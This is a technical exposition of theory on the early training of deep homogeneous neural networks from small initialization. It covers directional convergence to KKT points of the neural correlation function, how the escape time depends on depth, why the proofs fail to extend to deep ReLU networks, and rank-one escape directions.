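Kumar and Haupt make three assumptions about the network, as a function of its weights for each fixed input:

1. It is locally Lipschitz and definable.
2. It is homogeneous of some order $L>2$.
3. Its gradient is locally Lipschitz.

They also assume that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is locally Lipschitz, which holds for the square and logistic losses. The weights follow gradient flow from $\theta(0)=\delta\theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed unit vector and $\delta$ sets the scale.

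Under these assumptions there is a constant $\eta>0$, which does not depend on $\delta$, with the following property. For every tolerance $\varepsilon<\eta/2$ there are numbers $T$, $B$ and $\bar\delta$ such that, for every $\delta<\bar\delta$,

$$\|\theta(t)\|\le B\delta\qquad\text{for all } t\le \frac{T}{\delta^{L-2}}.$$

At the final time $t=T/\delta^{L-2}$, one of two things is true:

- $\|\theta\|\ge\eta\delta/2$, and the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and some KKT point $v_*$ with $N(v_*)\ge0$ is at least $1-(1+3/\eta)\varepsilon$;
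- $\|\theta\|\le2\varepsilon\delta$.

In the first case the weights have settled in direction while still of order $\delta$, and in the second they have shrunk towards zero. For a given dataset and network, the starting direction $\theta_0$ alone determines which case occurs. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* describes this using the stable set of a KKT point, which contains the starting directions from which gradient ascent on the NCF converges to that point in direction. In the two-weight example, the stable set of $(1,0)$ is every direction with $\theta_1>0$ and $\theta_1>\theta_2$. If neither weight is positive at the start, which holds for a quarter of the circle of starting directions, the weights shrink to zero.

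The theorem holds for any data, including data with random labels or poorly separated classes, and has no condition on balancedness or width. It gives no formula for $T$ and does not identify which KKT point the weights approach. It also allows $N(v_*)=0$, so a network whose units are all dead on the training data satisfies it trivially, since its weights never move.

Deep linear networks with at least three layers qualify, as do networks whose activation is $\max(0,z)^p$ or $z^p$ with $p\ge2$. Deep ReLU and leaky ReLU networks do not satisfy the third assumption. Networks with tanh activations have smooth gradients but are not homogeneous, so they do not satisfy the second.

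### The proof

The proof compares training with gradient ascent on the NCF. To make the comparison possible, Kumar and Haupt divide the weights by $\delta$ and slow the clock by $\delta^{L-2}$:

$$\tilde\theta(\tau)=\frac1\delta\,\theta\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\delta^{L-2}}\right).$$

Dividing by a positive number leaves the direction alone. Since $f$ has order $L$ and its gradient has order $L-1$, the powers of $\delta$ cancel almost everywhere, and for the square loss

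$$\frac{d\tilde\theta}{d\tau}=\sum_i\bigl(y_i-\delta^Lf(x_i;\tilde\theta)\bigr)\nabla f(x_i;\tilde\theta),\qquad\tilde\theta(0)=\theta_0.$$

With $\delta=0$ this is exactly gradient ascent on the NCF, $\frac{dv}{d\tau}=\nabla N(v)$ with $v(0)=\theta_0$. The slower time scale was new, since Kumar and Haupt (2024) had treated only order two, where the factor $\delta^{L-2}$ equals 1, in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They wrote that they were unsure whether higher orders behave similarly, because the gradient is then much smaller than the weights.

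The next step is to show that the ascent $v(\tau)$ converges in direction. Euler's identity gives $\frac12\frac{d}{d\tau}\|v\|^2=L\,N(v)$, and the normalized value $\bar N(v)=N(v)/\|v\|^L$ never decreases. If the ascent starts at a positive value $\gamma=N(\theta_0)$, then

$$\|v(\tau)\|^{L-2}\ge\frac{1}{1-L(L-2)\gamma\tau},$$

so the norm becomes infinite no later than $\tau=1/(L(L-2)\gamma)$. Order two has no such blow-up, since the growth there is at most exponential. Real training does not blow up either, because the residuals shrink once the outputs approach the labels.

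Definability guarantees that the direction converges, whereas an increasing $\bar N$ alone would still allow it to circle forever. Definability gives a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz-type inequality that bounds the direction's speed by the rate at which a function $\Psi$ of the remaining gap in $\bar N$ decreases. The direction therefore travels a finite total distance on the sphere, so it has a limit.

The limit must be a KKT point. Otherwise, the norm of the gradient's component tangent to the sphere would stay above a positive constant near the limit, and $\bar N$ would grow at a rate of at least a positive constant times $1/(T^*-\tau)$, where $T^*$ is the blow-up time. The integral of this rate up to $T^*$ is infinite, which contradicts the boundedness of $\bar N$.

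If instead $N(v)$ never becomes positive, the norm of $v$ never increases. It either falls to zero, which leads to the theorem's second alternative, or converges to a positive value, in which case the direction converges to a KKT point of value zero.

What remains is to show that training stays close to the ascent. Choose $T$ before the blow-up but late enough that $v(T)$ is within the tolerance, and let $K$ be a Lipschitz constant for the network's gradients over all weights that either path reaches by then. For the square loss the gap between the paths obeys

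$$\frac12\frac{d}{d\tau}\|\tilde\theta-v\|^2\le K\|y\|\,\|\tilde\theta-v\|^2+C\delta^L$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on the tolerance but not on $\delta$. Grönwall's inequality, which bounds a quantity whose growth rate is at most proportional to its size, limits the gap at time $T$ to order $\delta^{L/2}e^{K\|y\|T}$. Since $T$ and $K$ do not depend on $\delta$, a small enough $\delta$ makes the gap as small as required. A deep ReLU network has no finite $K$, and the argument stops there.

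In the two-weight example, each weight obeys $\dot v_i=v_i^2$ under the ascent, so $v_i(\tau)=v_i(0)/(1-v_i(0)\tau)$. If the weights start at $(0.8,0.6)$, the first becomes infinite at $\tau=1.25$, when the second has reached only 2.4, so the direction tends to $(1,0)$. The direction comes within 5 degrees of this limit at $\tau=1.21$, by which time the norm has grown by a factor of 25.

With $\delta=0.001$ the true weights then have norm 0.025, and the outputs have changed the residuals by about five parts in a million, so the idealized ascent is an excellent approximation. The proof's constants are far more conservative, and for this example its formula for $\bar\delta$ gives about $10^{-28}$, mostly because of the exponential factor. The theorem establishes that a threshold exists, but the proof's value for it is a poor guide to the scale at which the effect appears in practice.

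### How the waiting time depends on depth

Take $L$ scalar weights in a chain, all equal to $w$, trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$. The output is $w^L$, and while it is small each weight grows at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{L-1}(1-w^L)\approx w^{L-1}.$$

For $L=2$ the weight doubles every $\ln2\approx0.69$ units of time, whatever its size. For $L>2$ the time to double from $w_0$ is

$$\frac{1-2^{-(L-2)}}{(L-2)\,w_0^{L-2}}.$$

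| Layers | Doubling from 0.01 | Doubling from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 375,000 |

With four layers, going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes 4,950 units of time, and about three quarters of that is spent going from 0.01 to 0.02.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, prove the same dependence for deep linear networks with random initial weights of scale $s$. The weights take time of order $\log(1/s)$ to reach ordinary size with two layers, and of order $s^{-(L-2)}$ with $L \ge 3$ layers. In their harder tasks, much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs vary little. On these tasks, once the network has left the origin, the loss falls as a steeper power of time in deeper networks.

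The exponent in the saddle escape time depends on the number of layers that start small, not on the total depth. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study smooth activations such as tanh, GeLU and SiLU, which are not homogeneous but are nearly linear close to zero. If the first $r$ layers start at scale $\epsilon$ and the others at scale one, escape takes a time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for $r=2$ and $\epsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\ge3$. The result assumes that the target has a nonzero linear correlation with the inputs, and escape is faster when this correlation is stronger.

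For powers of ReLU, the order also exceeds the number of layers. With squared ReLU, a network with two weight matrices has order 3, and one with three has order $4+2+1=7$. For order 7, the waiting time in the theorem grows like $\delta^{-5}$, so halving the initial weights multiplies it by 32.

Kumar and Haupt do not spell out one consequence of the rescaling. In a two-layer network only the growth time depends on the initial scale, so smaller initial weights lengthen the gap between alignment and growth. Above order two, the alignment and growth times both increase in proportion to $\delta^{-(L-2)}$. In the two-weight example with $\delta=0.001$, the direction comes within 5 degrees at time 1,210, and the larger weight reaches ordinary size at about 1,250. With $\delta=10^{-6}$ both times are a thousand times longer, so their ratio is the same. Alignment still finishes while the weights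 are tiny, but it takes up nearly the whole plateau.

### The squared-ReLU experiment

Kumar and Haupt test the theorem on a network with 20 hidden neurons, squared ReLU activations and two trainable weight matrices. The network is homogeneous of order 3 in its weights. The 100 training inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 10 dimensions, and a random two-neuron network of the same kind generates the labels. They start from a random direction at scale $\delta=0.05$ and run 50,360 steps of gradient descent on the square loss with step size 0.02.

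At the end of the run the loss has barely changed, and the norm of the weights has grown by a constant factor but is still small. The cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the gradient of the NCF, which equals 1 at a KKT point of positive value, rises to nearly 1. This agrees with the theorem, at a scale much larger than the proof could justify. But it is one run at one value of $\delta$, so it does not test how the waiting time scales with $\delta$.

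The weights also show a pattern that the theorem does not predict. They look random at the start, but by step 50,360 only one row of the hidden matrix and one output weight are visibly different from zero, and both belong to the same neuron.

For this architecture, the proof suggests a reason that the paper does not give. The network is a sum of neurons $a_j\max(0,\langle w_j,x\rangle)^2$, each of order 3, so under the NCF ascent each neuron evolves independently and would diverge at its own finite time. The neuron that diverges first dominates the others, as the first weight did in the two-weight example.

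The other nineteen neurons therefore have not yet reached limiting directions of their own, and making $\delta$ smaller does not change this. In this respect, early directional convergence is weaker than neuron alignment in two-layer ReLU networks, where nearly every live neuron settles on a direction. With more hidden layers the neurons do not separate, and Kumar and Haupt leave open why gradient descent tends to reach such simple KKT points.

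### What changes while the loss stands still

A network's classifications depend on the direction of its weights, not their size, so they can change a great deal on the plateau. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) prove this in *The Accuracy Well* for deep linear networks with one output per class, trained on the square loss from small Gaussian weights, assuming the inputs have equal variance in all directions. As the initial scale goes to zero, and then the width to infinity, the network first classifies the training data as well as the least-squares solution does. Its accuracy then falls while its outputs and the change in loss remain vanishingly small.

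The decline happens because the part of the target with the largest singular value outgrows the rest, until the network is close to a rank-one map. Such a map multiplies one fixed vector of class scores by a number that depends on the input. It can therefore predict only two of the ten classes, those with the highest and lowest scores in that vector. For three or more layers, the theorem requires a unique largest singular value. It holds with probability tending to one for three layers, and for more layers the limiting probability is at least one half.

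The most extreme case uses a two-layer network and assigns each of $p$ inputs one of $p$ output classes at random. In the limit where $p$ and the width grow together, training accuracy rises to 100%, collapses to 0 and, if the network is wide enough, later returns to 100% and stays there. This recovery has not been proven for deeper networks started from random weights.

Gusev and colleagues also see the rise and fall in bias-free ReLU networks on images of handwritten digits, with accuracy lowest at about the time the loss starts to drop. They do not claim that the linear explanation applies to those networks.

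### Networks of order two

The order-two theorem of Kumar and Haupt reaches the same two alternatives under different assumptions. It does not need a locally Lipschitz gradient. It covers two-layer ReLU networks, and also ReLU networks of any depth in which only two weight matrices train and the others stay fixed, since the output is then homogeneous of order two in the trainable weights. For such networks the norm stays below $\sqrt C\,\delta$ up to the time

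$$T=\frac{\ln C}{4\beta\tilde\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the largest norm of the output vector over unit weights and $\tilde\beta$ depends on $\beta$ and the loss. The constant $C$ grows as the tolerance shrinks. Neither $T$ nor $C$ depends on $\delta$, in line with the constant doubling time for two layers.

If a network is a sum of parts with separate weights, each part either converges in direction to a KKT point of its own NCF or shrinks. In a two-layer network the parts are single neurons, so this recovers their alignment. In a run with 20 squared-ReLU neurons in the plane, with all output weights fixed at 1 so that the order was two, each neuron's angle settled at a KKT point of the one-neuron problem while the loss hardly changed. The neurons grew exponentially, so unlike in the order-3 run, none became infinite while the others were still turning.

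Extending the result to ReLU requires that gradient ascent on the NCF from the starting direction $\theta_0$ have exactly one solution, a property that Kumar and Haupt call non-branching. Without it, a solution can stay at a kink for an arbitrarily long time before leaving, in which case no single $T$ is late enough for all solutions. Networks with locally Lipschitz gradients always satisfy the condition.

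Kumar and Haupt can verify the condition for a single leaky ReLU neuron only near certain KKT points, and only when the output weight's absolute value exceeds the norm of the input weights. It is an open question whether a typical random initialization satisfies it for a two-layer ReLU network. Boursier and Flammarion do not need the condition, because their two-layer theorem holds for every solution of the flow.

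## Why the early-phase proof stops short of deep ReLU networks

In an appendix, Kumar and Haupt explain why the proof of their theorem for orders above two does not extend to deep ReLU networks. Most of the proof still works. The Clarke subdifferential of a network of order $L$ is homogeneous of order $L-1$, so rescaling the weights and time cancels the powers of $\delta$ as before. The next step is to show that training stays close to gradient ascent on the NCF. Because ReLU networks lack a locally Lipschitz gradient, Kumar and Haupt can say only that the two paths are close at the beginning, and they leave the rest to future work.

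That step concerns the direction of the whole weight vector. The two-layer proofs also describe where each neuron goes, using properties that are lost when a second hidden layer is added.

### Trajectories that separate at a kink

The problem appears even in a function of one weight, $|u|=\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)$. Under gradient ascent, $u$ moves away from zero at speed 1, so a start at $0.001$ reaches $1.001$ at time 1, and a start at $-0.001$ reaches $-1.001$. The gap grows from 0.002 to 2.002, and any two starts on opposite sides of zero end more than 2 apart, however close they were. On the smooth function $u^2/2$, the same starts end only 0.0054 apart, and halving the initial gap halves the final one.

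The proof for smooth networks depends on that proportionality. Training and NCF ascent start from the same point, but their velocities differ by a term of order $\delta^L$. At a kink like the one in $|u|$, an arbitrarily small difference in velocity can determine which side of the kink the weights move to.

Rounding off the kink in ReLU doesn't fix the proof. If the slope changes from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, it changes at a rate of about 100, so the Lipschitz constant $K$ in the proof is about 100. The proof bounds the squared gap between the two paths by a multiple of $\delta^L$, so the bound on the gap is of order $\delta^{L/2}e^{K\|y\|T}$. For $L=3$ and $\|y\|T=1$ this is $\delta^{3/2}e^{100}$, which is below 1 only when $\delta$ is below about $10^{-29}$. A rounded ReLU is also no longer homogeneous.

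Not every kink does damage. Under gradient ascent on $-|u|$, the starts at $\pm0.001$ both reach zero at time 0.001 and stay there, so the gap closes. The comparison of two paths therefore needs less than a Lipschitz gradient. It is enough that the velocity $F$ satisfies

$$\langle p-q,\;F(p)-F(q)\rangle\le K\|p-q\|^2$$

for some finite $K$. For $-|u|$ this holds with $K=0$. For $|u|$ with $p=\delta$ and $q=-\delta$, the left side is $4\delta$ and the right side is $4K\delta^2$, so no $K$ works for all $\delta$.

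Kumar and Haupt impose a one-sided condition of this kind in their order-two paper, which also studies weights that start near a saddle point instead of the origin. They show why the condition is needed using gradient descent on $(u_1|u_2|-1)^2$ near $(1,0)$. That point counts as stationary because its Clarke subdifferential contains zero. But at $(1+\delta,\delta)$ the gradient has length at least 1 for every $\delta$ below 0.1, and the weights leave quickly no matter how close to $(1,0)$ they start.

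In a two-layer ReLU network, the chain rule shows which kinks can be harmful by pushing weights away on both sides. When neuron $j$ starts responding to example $i$, $dw_j/dt$ gains the term $a_jy_ix_i$, which adds $a_jy_i\|x_i\|^2$ to the rate of change of $\langle w_j,x_i\rangle$. The kink can therefore push weights away on both sides if $a_jy_i$ is positive, but can only attract them or let them cross if it is negative. With balanced weights, $a_j$ never changes sign, so each kink keeps its type for the whole early phase.

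With a second hidden layer, a kink can change its type. Let $a_k$ be the output weight of second-layer neuron $k$, and let $V_{kj}$ be the weight from first-layer neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. The term gained at the kink is now $y_ix_i$ times the sum of $a_kV_{kj}$ over the second-layer neurons that are active on example $i$. Suppose $y_i=1$ and two second-layer neurons are active, with $a_kV_{kj}$ equal to $1$ and $-2$. The sum is $-1$, so the kink is harmless. If the neuron with product $-2$ switches off, the sum becomes $1$ and the same kink can repel.

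### How the order-two proof handles kinks

For order two, Kumar and Haupt replace the Lipschitz estimate with a stability theorem from a 1988 book by Filippov on differential equations with discontinuous right-hand sides. By this theorem, if the set of allowed velocities changes only slightly, every solution of the changed problem stays close to some solution of the original one over a fixed length of time. ReLU satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. But nobody knows in advance which solution of the NCF ascent the training will follow, so the proof works only if all of them have settled in direction by the chosen time.

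Their example of how this can fail is ascent on $u_1|u_2|$ from the point $(1,0)$. One solution stays there forever. For any $T\ge 0$, another stays until time $T$ and then follows $(\cosh(t-T),\sinh(t-T))$, whose direction tends to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. A solution can therefore stay arbitrarily long before leaving. The function $u_1|u_2|$ is the NCF of a single ReLU neuron $u_1\sigma(u_2x)$ trained on the inputs $1$ and $-1$, both with label 1. At $u_2=0$ the neuron is inactive on both inputs and can become active on either one.

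The non-branching condition removes the ambiguity. In this example it fails only on the half-line $u_2=0$, $u_1>0$, so almost every starting point satisfies it. Kumar and Haupt expect a similar statement for two-layer ReLU networks to be hard to prove. They note that Maennel and colleagues asserted uniqueness in almost all cases without a formal proof, and that a 2021 analysis of two-layer leaky ReLU networks by Lyu, Li, Wang and Arora made a similar assumption.

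Above order two, one more thing goes wrong. Filippov's theorem requires every solution to exist for the whole length of time in question. With order two this is automatic, because the weights grow at most exponentially. Add a layer to the example, so that the network is $a\,\sigma(v\,\sigma(wx))$ with the same two inputs and labels, and start the ascent at $a=v=1$, $w=0$. One solution is

$$a=v=\frac1{\cos t},\qquad w=\tan t,$$

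which becomes infinite at $t=\pi/2\approx1.57$. Another solution has not moved by then. No time is late enough for the slow solutions and early enough for the fast ones.

If the ascent has only one solution up to its blow-up time, this difficulty disappears, and the order-two argument seems to carry over. For the square loss, the velocity of the rescaled weights lies within order $\delta^L$ of the subdifferential of the NCF, so by Filippov's theorem, training stays close to the single solution up to any fixed time before the blow-up. The proof that the ascent converges in direction uses Euler's identity, definability and a chain rule, all of which hold for Clarke subdifferentials. Early directional convergence would then hold for ReLU networks of any depth from every non-branching start, but the argument gives no formula for how small $\delta$ must be. This is an inference that neither of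 the two papers states. If it is right, the only question left for the whole weight vector is whether random starting weights of a deep ReLU network are non-branching.

### Neurons that depend on one another

Even a complete answer to that question would not describe individual neurons. In a two-layer network, a neuron's velocity while the outputs are negligible depends only on its own weights and the data. A small three-layer network, constructed here for illustration, shows how this breaks down:

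$$f(x)=a\,\sigma\bigl(v_1\sigma(\langle w_1,x\rangle)+v_2\sigma(\langle w_2,x\rangle)\bigr).$$

The inputs are $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(1,1)$, both with label 1. In rescaled units, the weights start at $w_1=(1,0)$, $w_2=(-1,2)$, $v=(1,-2)$ and $a=1$, and follow NCF ascent.

The first neuron is active on both examples and the second only on $x_2$. The second-layer neuron initially receives $1$ on $x_1$ and $1-2=-1$ on $x_2$, so it is off on $x_2$ and that example has no effect on any weight. The second neuron's weights $w_2$ and $v_2$ therefore stay constant. The length of $w_1$, the weight $v_1$ and the weight $a$ all equal $g(t)=1/(1-t)$. The second-layer neuron's input on $x_2$ is $g^2-2$, which turns positive when $g=\sqrt2$, at $t\approx0.29$.

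At that moment the second neuron starts to move, and the velocity of $w_1$ jumps from $2\,(1,0)$ to $2\,(2,1)$, a turn of about 27 degrees, although $w_1$ has crossed no boundary and responds to both examples throughout. The timing depends on both neurons. With $v_2=-8$, the switch would come at time 0.65.

The boundaries also move. In a two-layer network they are perpendicular to the training inputs, which are fixed. Here the second-layer neuron's boundary for $x_2$ is perpendicular to the first layer's output on $x_2$, $(g,1)$, which changes during training. Between the start and the switch, that boundary turns by 9.7 degrees and the weight vector $v$ by 8.7 degrees, until they meet. Neither layer changes slowly enough for an analysis to treat it as fixed while the other settles.

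The two-layer arguments break down here because the function $G$, which each neuron climbs or descends, no longer depends on that neuron's direction alone. Min, Mallada and Vidal bound the alignment time for well-separated data by counting how often a neuron's own activations change, and that count would not include the jump in the example.

One way around the coupling is to drop the nonlinearity. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) studies how the weights of three-layer networks gather along a few directions early in training. It keeps only the leading-order part of the gradient flow, which makes the network behave much like a linear one, and shows that the solutions become infinite in finite time, unlike those for two layers. Reducing to a linear network makes sense when the activation is nearly linear close to zero. ReLU has a kink at zero and looks the same at every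 scale, so shrinking the weights never brings it closer to linear.

### Layers that stay at rank two

In deep linear networks, balancedness makes the rows of a growing weight matrix line up with one another. The off-diagonal entries of the conserved matrix cause this alignment, but ReLU networks do not conserve them. No other quantity that gradient flow conserves because of the architecture alone, whatever the data, can take their place. *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, 2025) proves that the known neuron-by-neuron laws are the complete set of such quantities for ReLU networks of any depth, with or without skip connections. Earlier work had proved this for two layers and checked deeper networks only by symbolic computation.

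The loss has visible consequences in the three-layer network above if the inputs are changed to $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(-0.6,0.8)$, still with labels 1. Start with $w_1=p\,x_1$, $w_2=q\,x_2$, $v=(p,q)$ and $a=\sqrt{p^2+q^2}$ for positive $p$ and $q$. Every neuron is exactly balanced. Because the inputs have a negative inner product, each first-layer neuron responds to one example only, and NCF ascent gives

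$$\frac{dp}{dt}=ap,\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=aq.$$

The ratio $p/q$ never changes. The two rows of the first weight matrix stay 127 degrees apart while their lengths grow without limit, and when $p=q$ the larger singular value is always exactly twice the smaller one.

Unlike the ReLU network, a linear network with the same data and starting weights also conserves $v_1v_2-\langle w_1,w_2\rangle$. For $p=q$ this quantity starts at $1.6p^2$ and stays there while $v_1$ and $v_2$ grow. Once they have grown tenfold, the cosine of the angle between the rows is $1-1.6/100=0.984$, so the rows are about 10 degrees apart. In the ReLU network the quantity grows in proportion to the squared weights, so it does not constrain the angle.

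The example does not depend on exact starting values. If each first-layer neuron responds only to its own data point and $v_1$, $v_2$ and $a$ are positive, the same pattern persists and the components of $w_1$ and $w_2$ perpendicular to $x_1$ and $x_2$ become negligible. Random initialization satisfies these conditions with positive probability, so early directional convergence can occur in a three-layer ReLU network without producing a rank-one layer. But the data here are special, and we can't infer from this example how often this happens with ordinary data.

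In deep networks, balancedness also no longer prevents weights from changing sign. In a two-layer network, it fixes the size of a neuron's single output weight, so that weight cannot pass through zero. When a neuron has several outgoing weights, balancedness fixes only the length of their vector, so individual weights can change sign. Suppose a first-layer neuron has output 1 on a positive example and an outgoing weight of $-0.1$ to a second-layer neuron that other inputs keep active and whose own output weight is 1. If no other example interferes, that outgoing weight rises at rate 1 and changes sign after 0.1 units of time. A first-layer neuron that has been turning away from an example can then start turning towards it.

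Recent two-layer proofs still rely on the fixed sign of each neuron's output weight. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, the neurons split into two groups, one with positive output weights and one with negative, and each group responds only to data of its own sign. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* uses the signs to show that growth does not undo alignment. Neurons with opposite signs point in nearly opposite directions, so few inputs activate both and they hardly interfere.

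### Partial results

The order-two result of Kumar and Haupt covers deep ReLU networks in which only two layers train, from non-branching starts. The two layers need not be adjacent. Freezing $a$ in the three-layer examples gives such a network. Its first-layer neurons still influence one another, and the boundaries of its second layer still move. So coupling between neurons does not prevent a theorem about the whole weight vector. It does matter for the more detailed claim that each neuron converges to its own direction, which Kumar and Haupt derive only for networks that are sums of parts with separate weights.

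With all layers trainable, the smooth proof should also survive along trajectories that avoid kinks or cross them cleanly, though this is again an inference. As long as no neuron switches on or off for any example, the output on the training set is a polynomial in the weights, and the Lipschitz estimate holds. A crossing is clean if the weights approach the kink and leave it on the other side at a definite speed. Suppose $u$ moves at speed 1 below zero and at speed 3 above it. If one trajectory trails another by $0.001$, it reaches the kink $0.001$ time units later, by which time the leader is $0.003$ ahead. The gap triples whatever its initial size.

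The switch in the first three-layer example is clean in this sense. The second-layer neuron's input on $x_2$ rises at a rate of 5.7 just before the switch and 26.9 just after, so a small difference in that input between two nearby trajectories grows by a factor of about 4.7. If a path makes finitely many such crossings before the chosen time, the factors multiply to a constant that doesn't depend on $\delta$, and a small enough $\delta$ still keeps training close to the ascent. But the factor grows without bound as the approach speed goes to zero, and no known result limits how often a deep network's neurons switch or how slowly they approach their boundaries.

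Marcotte and colleagues obtain a different kind of result for weights away from the kinks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes neither the network's output nor the products of weights along paths from input to output. These products are therefore natural variables for describing training. In networks of any depth, for a dense set of starting weights, they obey a closed system of equations in which the individual weights appear only through their starting values.

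The simplest case has no ReLU at all. If the output is $uvx$ with scalar weights and the loss is a function $\ell$ of the product $z=uv$, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\sqrt{\lambda^2+4z^2}\;\ell'(z),\qquad\lambda=u(0)^2-v(0)^2.$$

The individual weights enter this description only through the conserved difference $\lambda$. For ReLU networks, such a description holds only while the activation pattern on the training set stays the same. It is also not a mirror flow, a special form of gradient flow that often makes it possible to determine which solution training selects.

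Experiments suggest that the early phase of deep ReLU networks resembles the two-layer one. Kumar and Haupt cite a 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues in which the weights of three-layer ReLU networks converged along a few orientations early in training. However, the 2026 alignment proofs discussed above concern two-layer networks, and Chou and colleagues describe the deeper case as open. Depth causes difficulty even without ReLU. Chou and colleagues report a guarantee that gradient descent from small random weights on two-layer linear networks recovers a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements, but they describe the extension to three or more layers as open.

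## The directions along which a deep ReLU network leaves the origin

Nobody has proved that the small weights of a deep ReLU network with all layers trainable settle into a direction before they grow. The directions available to them are easier to study. Two groups of results, for ReLU networks of any depth, describe how close each weight matrix is to rank one along these directions.

### Escape directions and their speeds

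Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, call a weight vector $\rho$ of length $\sqrt L$ an escape direction if

$$\nabla N(\rho)=s\rho\qquad\text{for some } s>0,$$

and they call $s$ its escape speed. Here $N$ is the NCF, and at a kink $\nabla N(\rho)$ stands for some element of the Clarke subdifferential. An escape direction is a KKT point of the constrained NCF on a larger sphere. To see this, write $\rho=\sqrt L\,v$ with $v$ a unit vector. The gradient is homogeneous of order $L-1$, so

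$$\nabla N(v)=L^{-(L-1)/2}\,\nabla N(\rho)=L^{1-L/2}\,s\,v.$$

Euler's identity gives $N(\rho)=s$, so the speed is the value of the NCF at $\rho$. The NCF is also homogeneous of order one in each weight matrix separately. Applying the identity to one layer at a time gives $s\|W_l\|_F^2=s$, so every layer of an escape direction has Frobenius norm 1. This makes speeds comparable between networks of different depth.

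If the weights start at $r_0\rho$, gradient ascent on the NCF can keep them on the ray through $\rho$. Substituting $\theta=r\rho$ gives $\frac{dr}{dt}=s\,r^{L-1}$, and hence

$$r(t)=r_0e^{st}\ \text{ for } L=2,\qquad r(t)=\bigl(r_0^{-(L-2)}-(L-2)\,s\,t\bigr)^{-1/(L-2)}\ \text{ for } L>2.$$

For $L>2$ the weights become infinite at time $1/((L-2)\,s\,r_0^{L-2})$, so doubling the speed $s$ halves this time. In the special case of a chain of $L$ equal scalar weights, $\rho$ is the all-ones vector, the speed is 1 and $r$ is the common weight. Bantzis and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of $L$ in front of $s$, which is correct if one measures $s$ on the unit sphere.

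The outputs on the training set have total norm at most $r^L\|X\|_F$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, so the actual loss follows the NCF until $r$ approaches order 1.

Weights that don't start on the ray have to turn first. Bantzis and colleagues argue that when the weights are small, the direction moves much faster than the norm, because its speed is of order $\|\theta\|^{L-2}$ and the norm's is of order $\|\theta\|^{L-1}$. But the norm's relative growth rate is also of order $\|\theta\|^{L-2}$, so the alignment and growth times scale the same way when $L > 2$. For ReLU networks, they assume that the direction converges.

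They call the direction with the largest speed the optimal escape direction. It maximizes the NCF over the whole sphere.

### Rank-one directions exist for any data

One family of escape directions is easy to write down. Kumar and Haupt characterize it in a theorem on networks with a single output, any depth $L\ge2$ and the activation $\max(x,\alpha x)$, which is ReLU for $\alpha=0$ and leaky ReLU for small positive $\alpha$. The theorem concerns hidden matrices of rank one, $W_l=a_lb_l^\top$. For $\alpha\neq1$ it assumes that the entries of these vectors are nonnegative, except those of $b_1$. Scaled to the sphere of radius $\sqrt L$, such weights are a KKT point with nonzero NCF value exactly when

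$$W_1=a_1u^\top,\quad W_2=a_2a_1^\top,\ \dots,\ W_{L-1}=a_{L-1}a_{L-2}^\top,\quad W_L=\pm a_{L-1}^\top,$$

where all the vectors have length 1 and $u$ is a KKT point, again with nonzero value, of

$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \sum_i y_i\,\sigma^{L-1}(\langle u,x_i\rangle).$$

Here $\sigma^{L-1}$ means $\sigma$ applied $L-1$ times. Each layer therefore responds only to the activity pattern of the layer below, and only the first layer depends on the data. For the linear activation ($\alpha=1$), the same result holds without the sign condition, up to sign flips between layers.

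Applying ReLU repeatedly gives the same result as applying it once, so for ReLU the one-neuron objective is the function $G(u)$ that governs neurons in two-layer networks. For leaky ReLU, the slope on the negative side becomes $\alpha^{L-1}$, which is $0.001$ for $\alpha=0.1$ and four layers. Unless $G$ is zero everywhere, its maximum or minimum on the sphere gives a suitable $u$, with the sign of $W_L$ chosen to make the NCF positive. So a deep ReLU network has a rank-one escape direction for essentially any data, at any depth and width.

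Kumar and Haupt do not calculate the speed of such a direction, but the calculation is short. Each $a_l$ is a nonnegative unit vector, so the signal passes from layer to layer unchanged, and the network computes $\pm\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)$. The direction's speed is therefore $|G(u)|$ at any depth, which is also the rate at which a neuron resting at $u$ grows in a two-layer network.

The proof of the theorem starts from balancedness. At a KKT point with nonzero value, each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, so the entries of $a_l$ and $b_{l+1}$ are equal in absolute value. The sign condition then gives $a_l=b_{l+1}$. The upper layers therefore contribute only a fixed factor, and the KKT condition reduces to the one-neuron problem. The chain rule for Clarke subdifferentials gives only a set containing the true subdifferential, so Kumar and Haupt calculate the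 subdifferential directly near the solution.

To see which KKT points gradient ascent finds, they drew 100 inputs at random from the unit sphere in 10 dimensions and labels from a normal distribution. They ran projected gradient ascent, which rescales the weights to length 1 after every step, from random starting weights with a positive NCF. They did this 30 times for each of several activations, in networks with two and three layers. Every run ended with hidden matrices that were numerically rank one. In the worst of the three-layer ReLU runs, the second singular value was about one ten-thousandth of the first. The sign condition also held within numerical error.

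The ReLU solutions had several nonzero rows and columns, all multiples of one another, whereas squared ReLU left a single neuron. This makes sense because ReLU neurons with the same direction can share the weight without slowing the escape from the origin. Squared ReLU has a higher degree of homogeneity, so concentrating the weight in one neuron is faster.

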